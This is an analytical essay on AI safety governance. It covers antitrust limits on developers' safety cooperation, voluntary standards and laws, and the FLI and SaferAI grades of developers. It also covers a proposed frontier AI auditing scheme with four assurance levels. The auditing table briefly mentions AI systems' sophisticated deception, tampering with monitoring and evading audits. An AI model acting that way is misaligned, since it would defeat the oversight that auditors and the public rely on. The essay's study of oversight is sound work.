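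Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One noted that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected that defence, so AI companies can't assume that a good safety reason will excuse an agreement that restricts competition.

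A lot of cooperation is still possible. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it with sharing cybersecurity threats, which US regulators said in 2014 was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies designed it properly. AI developers can probably share details of attacks, model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences in the same way. Discussing models' abilities, training budgets or release dates is much riskier, because companies compete on these. Similarly, the experts surveyed in 2023 strongly supported the exchange of security information but not advance notice of new models.

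For security, companies could help an open standards body define SL3 and decide separately when to adopt it. They should not agree that nobody will release a model until everyone has reached SL4. For publication, they could share a review questionnaire, but a pact to withhold certain research for six months would be riskier. In either case, they should keep prices and product plans out of the discussion, let smaller developers take part, and check that the standard doesn't shut competitors out.

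Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. A favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits, although a court might find it persuasive. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

These limits create a problem for Anthropic's current policy, because some of its strictest measures depend on competitors doing the same, and the companies can't safely arrange that among themselves. A law requiring the same measures of everyone would meet that condition without an agreement between competitors.

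### Do voluntary standards delay laws?

Critics fear that governments will treat voluntary standards as a reason not to legislate. The White House Accord gives some support to this fear. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures.

Defenders reply that voluntary standards give legislators something to write into law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds and how they protect model weights, and most of the companies METR studied already had policies on both. Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, endorsed the bill. Legislators would have struggled to write these requirements in early 2023, when no developer had tried them.

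But a law based on companies' practices can have the same gaps. Few companies had made firm commitments about reviewing research before publication, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code makes such a review a central duty. A US law that restricted publication would also face free-speech objections. Companies can weaken a bill, too. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

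Three states enacted frontier AI laws within about three years of the first company policy, so voluntary standards don't prevent legislation, though nobody can know what California would have passed if companies had published no policies. The objection fits the federal government better, but Trump was already resisting new AI safety rules before the companies signed the Accord, so the Accord may be more a result of that resistance than a cause of it.

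People who negotiate a voluntary standard can reduce the risk of delay by giving it an expiry date and asking the companies to support a law with the same content. The Accord's signatories have acknowledged that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. A member of Congress could draft a bill that requires only the four layers, then ask each of the six companies to endorse it.

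## Grading developers on their safety standards

Customers, investors and legislators rarely have time to read a developer's policies and test results to check whether it keeps its promises. Several groups now read them and summarize their findings as a grade. The grade's usefulness depends on what information the graders could see and how they combined it.

### How to grade a developer

The grader should choose the criteria before looking closely at any company, because it is tempting to reward whatever a favourite company already does. Each criterion should describe something a company could clearly fail to do, such as naming the attackers it intends to stop or having someone outside the project review risky research before release.

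To gather evidence fairly, the grader should search the same kinds of documents for every company, use the same cutoff date, and then ask the companies about any gaps. The grader should give missing evidence its own label, because a company that discloses nothing may have good practices or none.

Graders should score a developer's promises separately from its conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share the results of its safety tests. A grader who read only the policy would have given xAI credit for openness.

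At least two people should score each criterion separately, using written descriptions of what each mark means. The company should see the draft while there is still time to correct it. The grader should fix factual errors and print any remaining objections, but keep control of the score.

The published result should include its uncertainty, because a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half gave a D. Readers also need to know the cutoff date for the evidence, which criteria nobody could assess, and whether a reasonable change in the weights would alter the ranking.

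### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year, partly to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside testing
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use
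- **Safety frameworks:** the content of frontier safety policies
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and whistleblowing
- **Information sharing:** what companies disclose, and their positions on regulation

The institute's staff sent each company a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, so the grades don't cover the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI's reorganisation or the embedded evaluators who arrived in the autumn.

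Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains they knew best. They could weight each indicator as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7.

| Company | Overall | Late 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
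|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
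| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company did badly on existential safety, and the reviewers called even the better attempts "entirely inadequate". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

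Testing had serious gaps even at the leading companies. None had run a controlled experiment to measure how much its graded model would help people cause harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and a description of how its models should behave.

Some indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that call might reasonably ignore the second indicator.

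### Comparing 2026 with 2025

The previous edition graded eight companies, as The Independent reported in December 2025. For the new one, the institute added Mistral and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. It kept the other 35 indicators and most of its reviewers, and added one new reviewer. Readers can therefore roughly compare the two editions, but small changes in grade mean little.

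OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ to a C, but a single reviewer's grade in one domain could decide which of the two it gets. Its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute itself calls it a C+ in one place. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them marked OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would rise by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

DeepSeek's fall from D to F is more convincing. If the letter boundaries stayed the same, its score dropped by at least 0.53. Both new indicators are in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the total score. That domain could explain the whole drop only if DeepSeek had scored close to an A in it in 2025, which is implausible for a company with a D overall.

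xAI's fall is harder to interpret. The new incident indicator counted against it because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people. It also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth, but the two companies it overtook had both fallen, so its rise in rank exaggerates its improvement.

### Scoring a policy line by line

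Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, read only companies' frontier safety policies. They scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks and governs the process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

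Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that a young industry was unlikely to meet. But a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything.

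The calculation for a single criterion is simple:

points = weight × score

One criterion is whether a policy describes how secure the model must be at each level of danger. It makes up half of its group's score, and OpenAI scored 10% on it. The other half depends on whether the policy describes the same thing in measurable terms. OpenAI scored zero there, so its group score was 5%.

That group makes up about 1.7% of the final score, so OpenAI's five points added less than a tenth of a point to its total. If OpenAI had matched G42's 90% on the first criterion, its total would have risen by only about 0.7 points. A buyer who cares mainly about stolen weights should therefore look up the security criteria and ignore the total.

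This method is good at detecting changes in wording. Google DeepMind lost points because its 2025 revision replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and xAI lost points for changing several commitments from "would" to "may". However, the study scores Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company rewrote its promises. SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection, but it is still a reason to discount G42's rank a little.

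Meta ranked above Google DeepMind in this study but below it in the Index. Meta's policy makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. Both rankings can be right, because the Index also counts tests, research and disclosures outside the policy.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose a grader scores two invented companies, Alder and Birch, on security and publication. Alder protects its model weights well but often withholds research without giving a reason. Birch has weaker security but reviews publications carefully.

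| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 80 | 50 |
| Publication | 40 | 75 |
| Total with equal weights | 60 | 62.5 |
| Total with 70% on security and 30% on publication | 68 | 57.5 |

Birch scores higher than Alder with equal weights, but Alder scores higher once security counts for more than about 54% of the grade, even though neither company has changed anything. A government worried about spies and a university worried about secrecy could each defend its own choice of weights.

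Now suppose the grader can't inspect Alder's security and knows only that it deserves a score between 50 and 90. With 70% of the weight on security, Alder's total could be anything from 47 to 75, so it might be well behind Birch or well ahead. An honest grader would report that range and give no ranking.

Real rankings can be just as sensitive to the weights. In the SaferAI study, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if the weight on reducing risks rose from 25% to 40% and the other three areas shared the rest equally.

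### Auditing a developer from inside

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' claims. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Depending on the depth of the audit, auditors could interview staff and examine models' internal workings, training records, the use of computing power, incident reports and meeting minutes.

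The auditors would judge the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one part can still mislead. They might test the public model while a riskier one runs internally. The company might change a filter the week after the test. It might also protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed, so a thief could steal the model's weights from there and bypass the public safeguards.

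The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels depended on heavy investment beginning soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and limited internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
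| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, decision records, staff across the company | Hidden training runs; problems in areas they didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and any decision, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
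| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's newer arrangement inside Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in the access it gives METR to staff and documents, although Anthropic withholds model architecture.

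Several features of the proposal are based on lessons from other industries. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors who depend on a few large clients, so AI auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. The idea that auditors should hunt for unexpected weaknesses, and not just work through a checklist, comes from security tests by hired attackers.

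Audited companies could correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record would include their objections. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about what it withheld. The audit's conclusions would lapse when the company made an important change, such as replacing a model or its safeguards.

A shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since even $1 million is trivial for a company raising billions. Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen US company auditors since the Enron scandal. They also want legal protection for good-faith auditing, audit requirements in government contracts, clearer rules on insuring AI risks, and research to make the two highest levels possible.

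The hardest problem is deciding who pays the auditors. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can hire someone else next year, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. METR and Transluce have avoided this by working without a fee, but donors may not be willing to fund audits of every developer for years. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that an independent body controls, would be safer.

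### What each method can establish

| Method | About security | About publication |
|---|---|---|
| Public scorecard | Whether the company has disclosed its security standard or suffered a known breach | What the company has released, such as test results and safety research |
| Policy review | Which attackers and controls the policy names, and how firm the promises are | Whether the company has promised to publish test results or review risky research |
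| Audit with inside access | Whether the controls worked on the systems and dates tested | Whether the company had honest reasons for withholding a sample of papers |

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, acknowledges that it can't assess what they spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. None of its 37 indicators, or the 65 criteria used by SaferAI, another grader, covers whether a company reviews research for dangers before publishing it. A developer could therefore get good grades from both while publishing recklessly or hiding research that embarrasses it.

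Security is especially hard to grade from public documents because a detailed description of the defences can help an attacker. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures in the SaferAI study, the highest of the 12 companies, after describing them over nearly three pages. Naming an encryption standard, as Amazon did, gives attackers little help. But a company that published its monitoring gaps or its exact response to an intrusion could earn a better grade while making theft easier.

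A public scorecard should cover only security facts that are safe to disclose, such as the number of serious flaws not yet fixed, and mark everything else "not assessed". Graders who gave a zero for undisclosed facts would penalize developers for sensible secrecy, while those who gave an average mark would hide how little they knew. An auditor can examine the rest and give the details to the developer's board.

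### Do grades improve conduct?

Critics object that grades reward paperwork. A company with good lawyers and weak controls can outscore one that protects its models well but writes little about it. Stelling and colleagues concede this but argue that developers should still document their most important practices publicly. Graders can limit the problem by lowering marks for bad conduct, as the Index reviewers did when they found that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy. Public grades also give companies a reason to promise more, which helps offset the caution encouraged by California's fines for broken promises.

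Another objection is that a few people's opinions decide the result. The Index averages its reviewers' grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can challenge any part of it.

The same people also appear in more than one of these projects. The Index bases its indicators for safety policies on SaferAI's, and two SaferAI scorers and Robert Trager, the newest Index reviewer, helped write the auditing proposal. Agreement among the three projects therefore does not amount to three independent confirmations. Publishing anonymous individual grades would help, as would recruiting reviewers from aviation, banking or other fields with no stake in AI safety debates.

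It is also unclear whether companies act on their grades. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, but it concerns companies in general. One of the four works they cite is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers, presumably included by mistake. Meta may have acted on its grade, since it named the executive who approves releases after the institute pointed out that it hadn't. But Meta was also preparing for new laws that required fuller policies, so the grade may have played no part.

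However, the four highest-ranked companies weakened their promises to pause even though the institute was grading them, and xAI stopped answering the survey. A company may respond to a bad grade by disclosing less.

Graders could test whether they influence companies. SaferAI writes a specific suggestion for each company on each criterion. In its next edition, it could send companies a random half of those suggestions, hold back the rest for a year, and see whether companies improved more on the criteria for which they had received suggestions.
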